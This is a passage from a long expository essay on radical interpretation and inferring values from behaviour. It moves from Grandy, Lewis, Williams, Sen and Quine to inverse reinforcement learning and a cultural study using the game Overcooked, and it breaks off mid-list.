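Davidson expects an interpreter to find that other people largely share her values. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a less demanding rule. It allows her to find deep differences, as long as she can see how someone who had lived those people's lives could have come to care about what they do. Grandy argued that an interpreter who aims for agreement will sometimes misunderstand people.

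### Why aiming for agreement can mislead

In Grandy's example, a man called Paul arrives at a party, looks at someone drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul is wrong about that man, but a philosopher with a martini is standing in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Siantonas (2023), who retells the story in a history of the principle of charity, explains that an interpreter who wanted to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible would have to decide that he meant the philosopher in the garden, when he obviously meant the man in front of him.

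Grandy's interpreter asks instead what she would have thought in Paul's position. She would have known nothing about the garden and might easily have mistaken the other guest for a philosopher, so she attributes that mistake to Paul. This is the principle of humanity, which Grandy defends on the practical ground that people translate one another mainly to predict what they will do. An interpreter knows from her own case how beliefs and desires fit together, and can use herself as a model of someone else.

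The model fails if a translation gives people attitudes that the interpreter cannot connect. Siantonas imagines a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. Most people would predict that he will dance anyway. If a translation said that he wanted to dance with an abacus, and believed that this would halve Leeds United's shots at goal, nobody would know what to expect of him.

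The martini case refutes only a crude form of charity. Davidson later wrote of optimising agreement rather than maximising it, and he allowed for mistakes that an interpreter can explain. But he still relied on truth more than Grandy did. Siantonas cites Davidson's surprising suggestion that nobody has ever really believed the earth to be flat, because a person so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about it at all. An interpreter who follows Grandy can accept that people did believe this, since she would probably have believed it too if she had lived before anyone had good evidence against it.

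She can treat desires the same way. Even if she would love to have the goods strangers offer in B, she may conclude that people there do not want them, provided she thinks a childhood like theirs would have left her uninterested too.

### Lewis and the problem of Karl

David Lewis developed a more exact theory in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes that an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body throughout his life, and which physical events depend on which others. From these facts she has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, how he would express them in his own language, and what his sentences mean.

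Davidson's interpreter has much less evidence, since she sees only how people behave and what is happening around them. Lewis can assume so much data because he is asking what makes it the case that Karl has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another, not how anyone could find out what Karl thinks. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) has adapted the problem to AI systems by adding facts about their computations to the data.

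Lewis proposes six constraints on a correct interpretation. He takes them from the common-sense theory that people use to understand one another every day.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly in his language, and expect this of one another |
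| Generativity | The meanings of Karl's sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | What Karl is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether one states them in his language or in the interpreter's |

Lewis prefers to use charity and rationalization together to fix Karl's attitudes first, and then to translate Karl's language. He thinks Davidson pays too much attention to what people say and too little to the rest of what they do. In the gift case, an interpreter following Lewis would first use all the behaviour of people in B, such as whom they visit and what they hide from guests, to try to work out what they want and expect. She would then decide whether a word of theirs means "debt".

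Lewis's principle of charity already contains much of Grandy's principle of humanity. Lewis first states a crude version, on which Karl's beliefs and desires should be the same as ours wherever possible, and then improves it. In the improved version, Karl and the interpreter share a way of learning from evidence and a set of basic values:

Karl's beliefs ≈ method(Karl's evidence)

Karl's desires ≈ values(Karl's beliefs)

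The interpreter's own beliefs and desires must fit the same two formulas, with the same method and values but her evidence instead of Karl's. Karl may therefore want things she does not, but she should normally be able to trace the difference to his beliefs, and those beliefs to what has happened to him.

This principle allows Karl to have different desires but not, in general, different basic values, so it is stricter than it may seem. Lewis uses the sign "≈" to allow some difference in basic values. He says upbringing can change them directly, as when someone learns to like raw eel. We can't tell from common sense how large such effects are, so he advises interpreters not to apply the principle too stringently.

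Suppose people in B hate owing because they think creditors will humiliate them, while people in A have no such fear. The two communities could then have the same basic values, such as a wish for respect. If people in B instead hate owing for its own sake, the difference is more like a difference in taste for eel. The debt-in-both reading assigns owing 0 in A and −3 in B in both cases, but only the difference in beliefs fits Lewis's formulas exactly.

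### What Lewis's theory does not claim

Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour. On his view, a state counts as a desire for fame because of what normally causes it and what it normally leads people to do. Philosophers often take him to mean instead that having a desire is just behaving in a way that an interpreter would explain by that desire. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) argues that this reading is mistaken and that Lewis's 1974 article encouraged it.

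The word "normally" refers to other people as well as Karl. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In working calculators of the same model, a certain electrical state stores a particular number. A faulty one in that state still has the number stored, even if it fails to use it properly. Similarly, a man in B may dread owing a stranger even if nothing he does ever shows it, because he is in a state that makes most people avoid debts.

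Lewis concludes that an interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's whole kind. He admits that it may be unclear which kind to choose. If the relevant kind is humanity, a single scheme covers both A and B, and people in the same inner state have the same attitude wherever they live. An observer with only two percentages cannot apply this test, but the test gives her a reason not to interpret each community in isolation.

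Elliott also rejects the idea that Lewis wanted to make people look as rational as possible. Lewis thought that ordinary people are only roughly rational and that common sense already allows for this. He also thought that an interpreter has to consider how Karl would have acted if he had learned something else, rather than consider his evidence and his actions separately and then compromise between them. Someone may be afraid of clowns, for instance, even if they never meet one.

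In Lewis's simplified model, a person has a probability P for each way things might turn out and a value U for each outcome. After learning a fact e, the person updates the probabilities but keeps the same values:

value of an option after learning e = sum of P(outcome given e) × U(outcome)

In the gift case, new information can help separate beliefs from meanings. People in B might refuse only because they think there is an even chance that the giver will demand a burdensome favour. If they learn that the giver is about to leave the country for good, that chance falls to zero and the value of accepting rises from −1 to +2. The logit rule then predicts that 88 percent will accept. But if accepting creates a debt whether or not anyone collects it, and people in B dislike the debt itself, the value stays at −1 and only 27 percent will accept. So an interpretation that fits what people do now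 may not fit what they would do with different information.

Elliott calls constraints of this sort "principles of fit". Lewis thought that even these would not rule out many rival interpretations, so he added "principles of humanity" to choose between them. These include presumptions about what people can want for its own sake and what they find plausible before they have any evidence. Elliott compares the principles of humanity to the fixed points of a temperature scale. The facts about which things are hotter than others do not determine a unique set of numbers, so scientists also have to choose a zero and a unit. On Elliott's account, the principles of fit apply first, and the principles of humanity mainly decide between interpretations that fit equally well.

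### Making people reasonable as well as consistent

The philosopher Robert Williams builds on Lewis in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). According to Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the basic theory is that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes best rational sense of how she is disposed to act, given what she perceives. Williams explains in *Normative Reference Magnets* that making rational sense of someone takes more than showing that she is consistent. A person may be perfectly consistent and still want a saucer of mud for its own sake, not mind any pain that will happen on a future Tuesday, or come to expect from ordinary experiences that the world will explode tomorrow.

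Williams calls consistency "structural" rationality and also requires "substantive" rationality, which he understands as responding to good reasons. Suppose a jeweller has examined 500 emeralds, all green, and goes on buying emeralds as before. An interpreter could say that he expects future emeralds to be green. She could also say that he expects those first seen after next January to be blue, and add whatever beliefs and desires would make his purchases consistent with this. Williams would have her choose the first interpretation, because 500 green emeralds are a good reason to expect more green ones.

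This requirement can favour a difference in value over a difference in meaning. Suppose that creditors in A have always been patient, while moneylenders in B once took many families' land. On the debt-in-B reading, people in A dislike owing as much as people in B do, although little in their lives has given them reason to. On the debt-in-both reading, people in A don't mind owing and people in B hate it, so each attitude fits the community's experience. An interpreter who follows Williams has some reason to prefer the debt-in-both reading, even if she dislikes debts herself and would find it easier to assume that everyone does. But the argument supports only a difference in how the two communities feel about owing, because people in A might not mind a debt even if a gift doesn't create one there.

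Williams also gives an argument about moral words. He imagines two societies, Utilitas and Kantopia. People in Utilitas blame anyone who fails to produce as much happiness as possible, and people in Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way they could not will as a general law. Each society has a word, W, for the acts it blames people for. They disagree about whether killing one innocent person to save many others is W.

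Williams argues that the word W means "wrong" in both societies because it plays the same part in their lives. People who judge an act to be W blame whoever did it, unless there is an excuse, and wrongness is what makes blame reasonable. An interpreter who makes both societies as reasonable as she can will therefore translate both words as "wrong" and conclude that the two sides really disagree. One could instead say that W means "reduces happiness" in one society and "breaks a general law" in the other, so the two sides are talking past each other. Lillehammer found a similar idea in the more ambitious version of Davidson's argument.

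The argument depends on moral assumptions, including that wrongness is what justifies blame. Williams accepts that readers who doubt its conclusion may treat it as evidence against his theory. Dogramaci (2021), who defends the common-sense view that there are moral facts, criticises Williams's attempt to establish moral disagreement by interpreting people as being as rational as possible.

Even if the argument succeeds, knowing what people in A and B mean by "wrong" does not tell an observer what they take an act to be. People in B might say that it is wrong to accept a large gift from a stranger, and people in A might say that it isn't. If "wrong" means the same in both places, they appear to disagree. But both might think it wrong to take on debts that one doesn't intend to repay, and differ only because accepting the gift creates a debt in B but not in A.

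### When two options are really one

Every method of inferring values from choices depends on deciding when two people, or one person on two occasions, face the same options. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), the economist Amartya Sen showed how difficult this can be with the example of a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes one if two are left in the basket, but politely takes nothing if only one is left.

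Economists usually assume that removing an option someone would not have chosen doesn't change her choice. The guest breaks this rule. She takes one of two apples, but takes nothing if the apple she would have left is removed. No fixed values can explain her choices, because an apple must be worth more to her than nothing when the basket holds two and less when it holds one.

The problem disappears if the observer describes the options more fully. She might value taking an apple and leaving another at +1, taking nothing at 0, and taking the last apple at −1. Her choices are then consistent, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of several. The debt-in-B reading explains the gift in the same way. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about what the person is trying to do.

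Beliefs can have a similar effect. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She may think of tea as she did before, but have learned something about her host from the offer.

However, observers who can redescribe options freely can make any behaviour consistent. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. An observer can treat "tea on Monday" and "tea on Tuesday" as different options, do the same for coffee, and give a value of 1 to whatever he chose and 0 to whatever he refused. No option appears twice, so the values can never conflict, but the observer also can't use them to predict what the man will choose on Wednesday.

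The same trick would let an observer explain away differences in value between communities. She could call "accepting a gift in A" and "accepting a gift in B" different acts, and say that everyone in both places values the first at +2 and the second at −1. She would then have attributed a difference in choices to a difference in meaning without learning anything about either community.

The British philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Under his proposal, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between staying home and climbing, he climbs, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

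Maurice's preferences seem circular. He can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains differs from staying at home after turning down Rome. On Broome's rule, this reply succeeds only if avoiding this kind of cowardice is a reason to prefer one of these over the other. If it is not, staying at home is the same option both times and Maurice is inconsistent.

Susan Hurley defended a similar view in *Natural Reasons* (1989). She argued that requirements of consistency rule nothing out unless there are limits on what can count as a reason for a choice. Nobody can apply these consistency requirements without first making some judgement about what is worth caring about.

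Broome's rule excludes the empty redescription of the gift, because being given in A rather than B is not in itself a reason to accept or refuse a gift. Owing the giver is a good reason to refuse, so an observer may treat "accepting and owing" as a different option from "accepting and not owing". But the rule only determines which descriptions are admissible, so the observer still has to investigate whether accepting a gift in B creates a debt.

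### Different rankings of shared values

David Wong, a philosopher who defends a moderate form of moral relativism, answers Davidson in *Natural Moralities* (2006). Wong accepts that people need common ground to understand one another, but he denies that they must agree on which values come first. Some moralities put community and the duties of particular relationships first, and others put individual rights first. Someone who grew up with a morality of rights probably also cares about her family and friends. She can understand people who put community first by imagining that she gave more weight to something she already values.

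She may even come to think that a reasonable person could choose their way of life over hers. Wong calls this "moral ambivalence". On Wong's account, understanding the other side better can make her less confident that only one ranking is correct, whereas Davidson expected people who fully understood one another to agree on basic values.

Wong thinks an adequate morality has to help people cooperate and has to suit human nature. He therefore expects every adequate morality to include some norm of returning the good that others do. If he is right, people in A have some idea of owing a favour, even if they take large gifts from strangers without a second thought. They may not apply the norm to such gifts, which would be a difference in meaning, or they may apply it but give it little weight, which would be a difference in value. Both are possible on Wong's argument, and deciding between them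 requires further evidence.

### Who decides what is intelligible

Lewis anticipated the complaint that an interpreter who decides what Karl ought to believe and desire is only following her own opinion. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he asked. Davidson gave a similar reply to the charge of projection. The answer is fair, but it doesn't show that the interpreter's judgement is reliable.

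Philosophers disagree even about their standard example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Lewis thought it would be unintelligible, while Lillehammer thinks an interpreter might make sense of it. So an observer from A and one from B may well also disagree about whether someone could hate being given things.

Lewis's best defence is that he takes the standards from a common-sense theory of persons, which he regards as common property rather than any particular interpreter's. Elliott compares people's knowledge of this theory to their knowledge of grammar, whose rules they follow without being able to state them. If people in A and B use the same theory, an observer from either place can rely on it. But whether they do depends partly on how people in each place understand one another, so she cannot assume it.

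Williams appeals to facts about what is reasonable rather than to shared opinion. If there are such facts, they do not depend on where the interpreter comes from, but she can only work from her beliefs about them, which do. His theory may better explain what makes an interpretation correct without making the correct one easier to find.

The interpreter's values therefore still affect the result, though less than they do under a rule of agreement. An interpreter who loves possessions can accept that people in B don't, because she only has to understand how that could happen. The greater danger is that she will understand too easily, since she can invent a childhood that would explain almost any desire. She therefore needs evidence that people in B actually had such childhoods, and she needs to use her interpretation to predict something she has not yet observed. Grandy's emphasis on prediction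 is useful here, because a prediction can fail even when the story behind it seemed natural.

### Looking for the difference in the gift case

All three readings of the gift are intelligible if the people concerned have the right history. Even the gain-only reading, which charity counts against, makes sense if people in B are herders who move every few weeks and carry everything they own. Large gifts would then be a nuisance. An observer could check whether people in B live like this, and whether they also turn down goods that arrive anonymously.

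The two readings that involve debt are harder to separate, because they differ only about A. A thorough study of life in B might explain why people there hate debts so much, but it could not show whether gifts in A create no debts or create debts that nobody minds.

Suppose strangers in A offer the same gift but say that anyone who takes it will owe them a small favour. If people in A dislike owing as much as people in B do, the value of accepting falls from +2 to −1, and the share who accept should fall from 88 to 27 percent. That drop would rule out the debt-in-both reading. If people in A do not mind owing, the share should stay at 88 percent, which would rule out the debt-in-B reading. An unchanged share would not show that ordinary gifts in A create debts, because people who don't mind owing would accept whether or not a gift created a debt.

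The test works only if people in A take the announcement seriously. If they think it is a joke, or the sort of thing generous people say, 88 percent will still accept, and the observer will wrongly conclude that they do not mind being in debt.

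## The view that behaviour cannot settle the question

To guard against this mistake, the observer could ask people in A what they took the announcement to mean. But she would have to interpret their answers, and could get those wrong too. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that an interpreter can never remove this kind of doubt, however much behaviour she observes.

### The field linguist

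Quine imagines a linguist who reaches a people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether people agree, so she must first learn to recognise yes and no. She can't trust gestures, which vary from place to place. Suppose people always answer either "Evet" or "Yok". She repeats back to them things they have just said, and if they usually answer "Evet", she takes it to mean yes.

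The linguist can now work out in which situations a speaker would say yes to "Gavagai?" and in which he would say no. Quine calls these two sets of situations the sentence's "stimulus meaning". If they match the situations in which she would say yes or no to "Rabbit?", her translation fits this evidence. The match is rarely perfect. A local may say yes before any rabbit appears, because he has noticed a fly that lives only around rabbits. The linguist then has to decide whether the word covers more than rabbits or the speaker knows more than she does.

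Her difficulties increase when she treats "gavagai" as a word and not as a whole sentence. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts, and "gavagai" could mean either. She might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the answer is yes, the word seems to mean the whole animal. But her question contains a local expression that she has translated as "is the same as". If it means "belongs to the same animal as", people talking about rabbit parts would also answer yes. Both translations of "gavagai" fit the answer, because she can make up for a change in how she translates one word by changing how she translates another.

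Quine concludes that linguists could write two translation manuals that both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate many sentences in ways that are not equivalent. But he adds that the more directly a sentence depends on what the speaker can see or hear, the less its translation can vary. There is little room for rival translations of "It is raining", but much more for B's word for "debt", because nobody can see a debt.

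### Whether there is anything to know

Someone could accept all this and still think that the speaker means rabbits and that nobody can prove it. Quine denies that there is any such fact for the linguist to miss. On his view, saying that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is only choosing a manual that translates it that way.

Quine's reason is that every genuine difference between people must involve a physical difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*. Most statements about beliefs meet this condition, since the nervous system of someone who expects rain is in a different state from that of someone who doesn't. Some do not, such as Quine's example of the belief in the essential nobility of man, which is hard to tell apart from lip service. In such a case, no behavioural test could provide evidence either way, and nothing in the person's nervous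 system would settle whether they hold the belief.

Quine's *Word and Object* is mainly about language, but the article *The intentionality of observation* describes his view as covering desires and motives too. On this reading, even all possible evidence could not determine whether two people desired the same thing.

An observer of A and B therefore faces two sceptical claims. The weaker is that gifts in A either create debts or don't, but behaviour will never show which. The stronger is that nothing about the people in A makes either answer correct. Evidence that two readings fit the same choices supports only the weaker claim. Lewis, for example, could accept the weaker claim and reply that people's inner states determine which reading is correct. To establish the stronger claim, a sceptic has to argue that the physical facts don't determine the answer either.

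### Relabelling a set of choices

The sceptic can prove a version of Quine's argument that applies to choices. Let m be the rule that gives each action its construal; for example, m(accept) might be "going into debt". Let u be the rule that gives each construal a value. An action a has the value u(m(a)), and under the logit rule people's choices depend only on these values.

Let s be any one-to-one relabelling of the construals. It replaces each construal with one from the same list and never uses the same replacement twice, so it has an inverse, s⁻¹, that undoes it. A rival reading then uses the rules

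m\*(a) = s(m(a))

u\*(c) = u(s⁻¹(c))

where c is any construal. The value of an action on the rival reading is

u\*(m\*(a)) = u(s⁻¹(s(m(a)))) = u(m(a))

Every action keeps its old value, so the two readings predict the same choices from any set of these actions.

Suppose people in B can accept a gift, decline it, or offer something of equal worth in exchange. In the rival reading below, s replaces "debt" with "independence", "independence" with "fair trade", and "fair trade" with "debt".

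| Action | Share who choose it | Original reading | Rival reading | Value on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9% | Going into debt | Staying independent | −1 |
| Decline | 24% | Staying independent | Making a fair trade | 0 |
| Exchange | 67% | Making a fair trade | Going into debt | +1 |

On the rival reading, people in B enjoy being in debt. They rarely accept gifts because they think accepting a gift would make them independent, and they dislike independence. With three construals there are six possible readings, including the original, and with ten there are more than 3.6 million.

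Relabelling can also turn a difference in value between communities into a difference in meaning. Suppose the shares in A are reversed, so that 67 percent accept and 9 percent exchange. If the actions mean the same in both places, people in A like debt and dislike fair trades. But if accepting counts as a fair trade in A and exchanging counts as going into debt, people in A have the same values as people in B. This relabelling works because A's three numbers are B's in a different order. If accepting were worth +2 in A, the observer would have to add a construal that B lacks, such as "receiving a blessing", and the choices would not rule it out.

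### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have found a similar problem in choices made over time. Let r(x, a) be the immediate reward for taking action a in situation x, and let γ be the discount factor. Pick any number Φ(x) for each situation, which researchers call its potential, and define a new reward:

r\*(x, a) = r(x, a) + Φ(x) − γ × (average Φ of the situations that a leads to)

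Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the new reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Under this reward, each situation x is worth Φ(x) more than before. The reward subtracts γ times the average potential of the next situation from an action's value, but the action regains that amount because the next situation is also worth more. The value of every action available in x therefore rises by the same amount, Φ(x). Since the logit rule depends only on differences between the values of actions, people choose as before.

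Kang also states the converse, which he credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). If the observer knows the discount factor and what each action leads to, two rewards predict the same behaviour only if they differ by a potential in this way.

Suppose that anyone in B who accepts a gift today is in debt tomorrow, after which the debt ends. Suppose also that people give tomorrow half the weight of today (γ = 0.5). They might like the goods and hate owing. Setting Φ to 6 for being in debt and 0 for everything else produces a rival account that predicts the same choices, in which they dislike taking things from strangers and do not mind owing at all.

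| | People dislike owing | People dislike taking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for accepting today | +2 | −1 |
| Reward for being in debt tomorrow | −6 | 0 |
| Value of accepting today | 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1 | −1 + 0.5 × 0 = −1 |
| Share who accept | 27% | 27% |
| Share who accept if a new law cancels such debts overnight | 88% | 27% |

The two accounts predict the same behaviour until the law changes. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that differ by a potential predict the same behaviour while actions keep their present consequences, but may predict different behaviour once those consequences change. Observing the same people in settings where the consequences differ enough can remove most of the ambiguity.

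Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that fits any behaviour. The observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the share of people who choose it. For the gift in B, this gives log 0.27 = −1.31 for accepting and log 0.73 = −0.31 for refusing. The difference of −1 reproduces the observed shares exactly, but the observer has only restated what people do.

These results assume that the observer already knows how people weigh the future and what they expect, but usually she has to infer those too. An even chance of having to do a favour worth −6 was enough to explain the 27 percent in B. One chance in four of a favour worth −12 would explain it equally well, and so would a favour worth −6 that is sure to come but that people give half weight because it lies in the future. Choices alone do not separate values, beliefs and patience. By Rawat and Rust's count, a model with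 ten situations and three actions has 321 unknown numbers, and the choice probabilities supply only 20 known ones.

### Whether simplicity can choose between readings

The two readings of B's three actions are equally simple, since each consists of three construals and three values. An observer therefore cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one, as scientists usually do when several theories fit their data.

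Choosing the simplest explanation can also favour the wrong reading. Some early methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect favoured reward functions with mostly zero rewards. In the debt example, the explanation that people dislike taking has one nonzero reward, while the explanation that they dislike owing has two. Such a method would select the first explanation even if people in B actually disliked owing.

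Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", a rule for turning rewards into behaviour. The planner contains everything about how the person pursues what she wants, including her mistakes. It also includes how she interprets her situation, so the result bears on differences in meaning too.

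Consider a beginner at chess who has just lost her queen. Most people would say that she wants to win and overlooked a bishop. At least three other explanations fit every move she makes:

- she plans perfectly, and wants to make exactly the moves she makes;
- she plans as badly as possible, and wants to avoid exactly those moves;
- she wants nothing, and her moves have no connection with any goal.

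Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can state it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the beginner's behaviour has length L. A programmer can turn it into the perfect-planning explanation by adding a fixed instruction, "reward whatever this program does". The other two explanations also need only a short addition. No explanation can be much shorter than L, because running its planner on its reward function would reproduce the behaviour. All three absurd explanations are therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the simplest possible one.

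The two researchers also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people accept is likely to be more complex. It classifies some moves as mistakes, which is information the moves themselves don't contain, and a program that includes this information is usually longer. A preference for simplicity would then count against that explanation.

Asking the beginner what she wanted does not get around the result, because speech is also behaviour. If she says "I was trying to win", she could still be a perfect planner who wanted to say those words. Excluding the three absurd explanations by hand does not help either. Anyone can take the ordinary explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before using them. The new explanation is almost as short and predicts the same moves. A machine that relied on it to give the beginner what she wanted would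 help her lose, because it would treat losing as her goal.

The fixed distance depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "she wants to win but makes mistakes" takes very few symbols, and a preference for simplicity would then favour that explanation. But the designer would first have to decide what people typically want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions of this kind, which they call normative, in addition to behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

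### What behaviour shows about a changed setting

An observer who cannot tell what people value may still hope to predict what they will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far she can do this when the setting changes. They write about AI systems, but their results apply to anything that acts as their model assumes.

They give the observer more information than she would normally have. She sees each decision, its outcome and how good that outcome is for the agent. She also knows that the agent chooses what it expects to be best and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the present setting. She does not know its other beliefs about causes.

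In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y. Forty percent of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Among those patients, X works for everyone and Y works for half. Doctors now plan to give all patients a second drug that brings their blood pressure into that range. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The answer depends on what the AI expects for the other 60 percent of patients, whom nobody has seen with their blood pressure in that range. If it expects Y to work for all of them and X for none, it will expect success rates of 80 percent for Y and 40 percent for X, and will choose Y. If it expects the reverse, the rates are 20 percent for Y and 100 percent for X, and it will choose X. The observer can work out that X's expected advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, but she can't rule out either choice.

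She could do so if the new setting were more familiar. Suppose 90 percent of patients had already been in the range. Even on the assumptions least favourable to X, X would work for 90 percent of patients and Y for at most 55 percent, so the AI would not choose Y. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can exclude a decision. They also prove that if the AI learns that some part of the setting has changed but not how, an observer cannot exclude any decision based on its past behaviour.

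Even in the present setting, an observer cannot infer some beliefs from behaviour. One definition of fairness requires that a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair.

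An observer of A and B, unlike the observer in these theorems, does not see how good each outcome is for people. Bellot and colleagues consider this case too. If nothing connects what the observer measures with what the agent is pursuing, she can infer nothing about its choices in a new setting. If she may assume a close connection, she can again put limits on those choices, although wider ones. In the medical example, if the AI judges a patient well at least 90 percent of the time when the medical test indicates that the patient is well, the lower limit on X's advantage falls from −40 to −64 points.

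### People do understand one another

The obvious reply to the sceptic is that people interpret one another successfully all the time. Traders, translators and married couples from different communities make plans together, and the plans usually work.

This success is good evidence against some rival readings. The consequences of actions keep changing in daily life, so someone who thought that people in B disliked taking, when they disliked owing, would sooner or later make a wrong prediction. It is not evidence against relabelled readings, which predict the same choices as the original. It is also consistent with Quine's view. He agrees that translation manuals work and claims only that more than one manual would work.

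Armstrong and Mindermann can also accept the reply. On their account, people understand each other because they assume a good deal about what others want and what counts as a mistake. Two people who grew up together probably make the same assumptions. An observer who comes to B from elsewhere may not share the assumptions people in B rely on, so she can take only limited reassurance from the fact that neighbours understand each other.

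### Rivals that change no prediction

Another reply is that the observer often doesn't need to choose. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that behaviour can determine how much better one way of acting is than another without determining the rewards. Changing a reward by a potential adds the same amount to the total value of every way of acting from a given starting point, so the differences between them don't change.

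Suppose someone who has moved to B wants to know whether, by the standards of people there, accepting a gift is worse than refusing it, and by how much. The difference is −1 whether we assume that people dislike owing or that they dislike taking, and even the reward made from the logarithms of the shares gives −1. Van der Laan and colleagues use this by treating those logarithms as if they were the real rewards.

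This reply answers the weaker sceptical claim as long as actions have the same consequences as before. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about changed settings are also safe, but others are not, such as predictions about the law that cancels debts. A government considering such a law would need to find out whether people in B dislike owing or taking, which it could not learn from their old behaviour.

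### Absurd rivals and plausible ones

Most relabelled readings are absurd. Nobody would seriously suggest that people in B love being in debt and think that even exchanges put them in debt. But the sceptic can point out that we judge these readings absurd by relying on assumptions about what people are like, such as those of Lewis or Williams, so behaviour alone has not ruled them out.

But if "debt" has its ordinary meaning in the rival reading, that reading implies much more than the three percentages. People who think they are in debt try to repay, and make excuses when they can't. If people in B do neither after an even exchange, the rival reading is wrong. The observer could save it by relabelling repayment and excuses as well, and then everything connected with them. By the time all of B's behaviour fitted, "debt" in her reading would play the same part as "fair trade" in the original.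 The two readings would then seem to differ only in their choice of words.

"Gavagai" poses a similar difficulty. If it means "rabbit part", people should agree that a brown rabbit with a white tail contains a white gavagai. If they don't, the linguist has to translate their word for "white" as "part of a white animal", and then translate it differently when they apply it to a hut. The philosopher Gareth Evans raised objections of this kind in the 1970s. They do not prove that every rival manual must fail, but they show that Quine's claim depends heavily on adjustments that nobody has carried out for a whole language.

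An observer of A and B should worry only about plausible rival interpretations. Some behaviour, such as suing defaulters, would almost settle whether gifts in A create debts. But suppose people there remember for years who gave what, joke about it at weddings, and never ask for anything back. One observer may call this a debt that nobody minds and another may call it no debt at all, and both may correctly predict what people in A will do in any situation. Quine's stronger claim is most convincing here, because the two observers may disagree only about how broadly to apply the word "debt".

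## The view that a good model can recover values from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour and a preference for simplicity cannot settle what people want. Researchers can still add further assumptions and try to choose ones close enough to the truth to give useful answers. Most work on value learning does this, usually through inverse reinforcement learning, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the field's primary paradigm.

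A researcher comparing communities can try to hold meanings fixed by giving everyone the same task. If people understand the task the same way and expect the same results, those who act differently must want different things. Alternatively, she can let meanings vary by building a model that includes several ways of understanding the task, then inferring from people's behaviour both how they understand it and what they want.

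### A cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, play the same simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in adjoining kitchens. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, pours the cooked soup into a bowl and delivers it, which earns ten points. A round lasts 60 seconds, and the screen shows each chef's score separately.

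The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for each one. The left-hand chef can leave an onion for the other on a counter between the kitchens, called the "cooperation bridge". This saves the right-hand chef a long walk, but it earns the giver no points and takes time the giver could have spent making soup.

Participants played on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. They did not know that a computer program controlled the other chef. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed, and an exclamation mark appeared on the screen. In round 2, the researchers randomly gave half the participants a partner that left onions for them and the other half a partner that never did.

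The researchers expected Latino participants to share more, because earlier studies had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average than White Americans. In round 1, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions (SD 0.28) for each soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14 (SD 0.21). Chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p < 0.001), but the two groups overlapped a great deal, since their averages were only about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

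### Fitting a reward function to each group

To learn each group's rewards, Oliveira and colleagues used only the recordings from round 1. They extracted every stretch of play from when a participant picked up an onion to when the participant put it on the bridge or in the pot. Of the 2,958 stretches, 476 ended at the bridge. They described each moment with 18 numbers, which recorded details such as where the chef was standing, whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other chef was holding one. A small neural network converted these numbers into a reward.

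The network began with arbitrary rewards. The researchers then repeated three steps:

1. They trained a simulated chef to collect as much of the current reward as possible.
2. They compared how often the simulated chef and the human players got into each situation.
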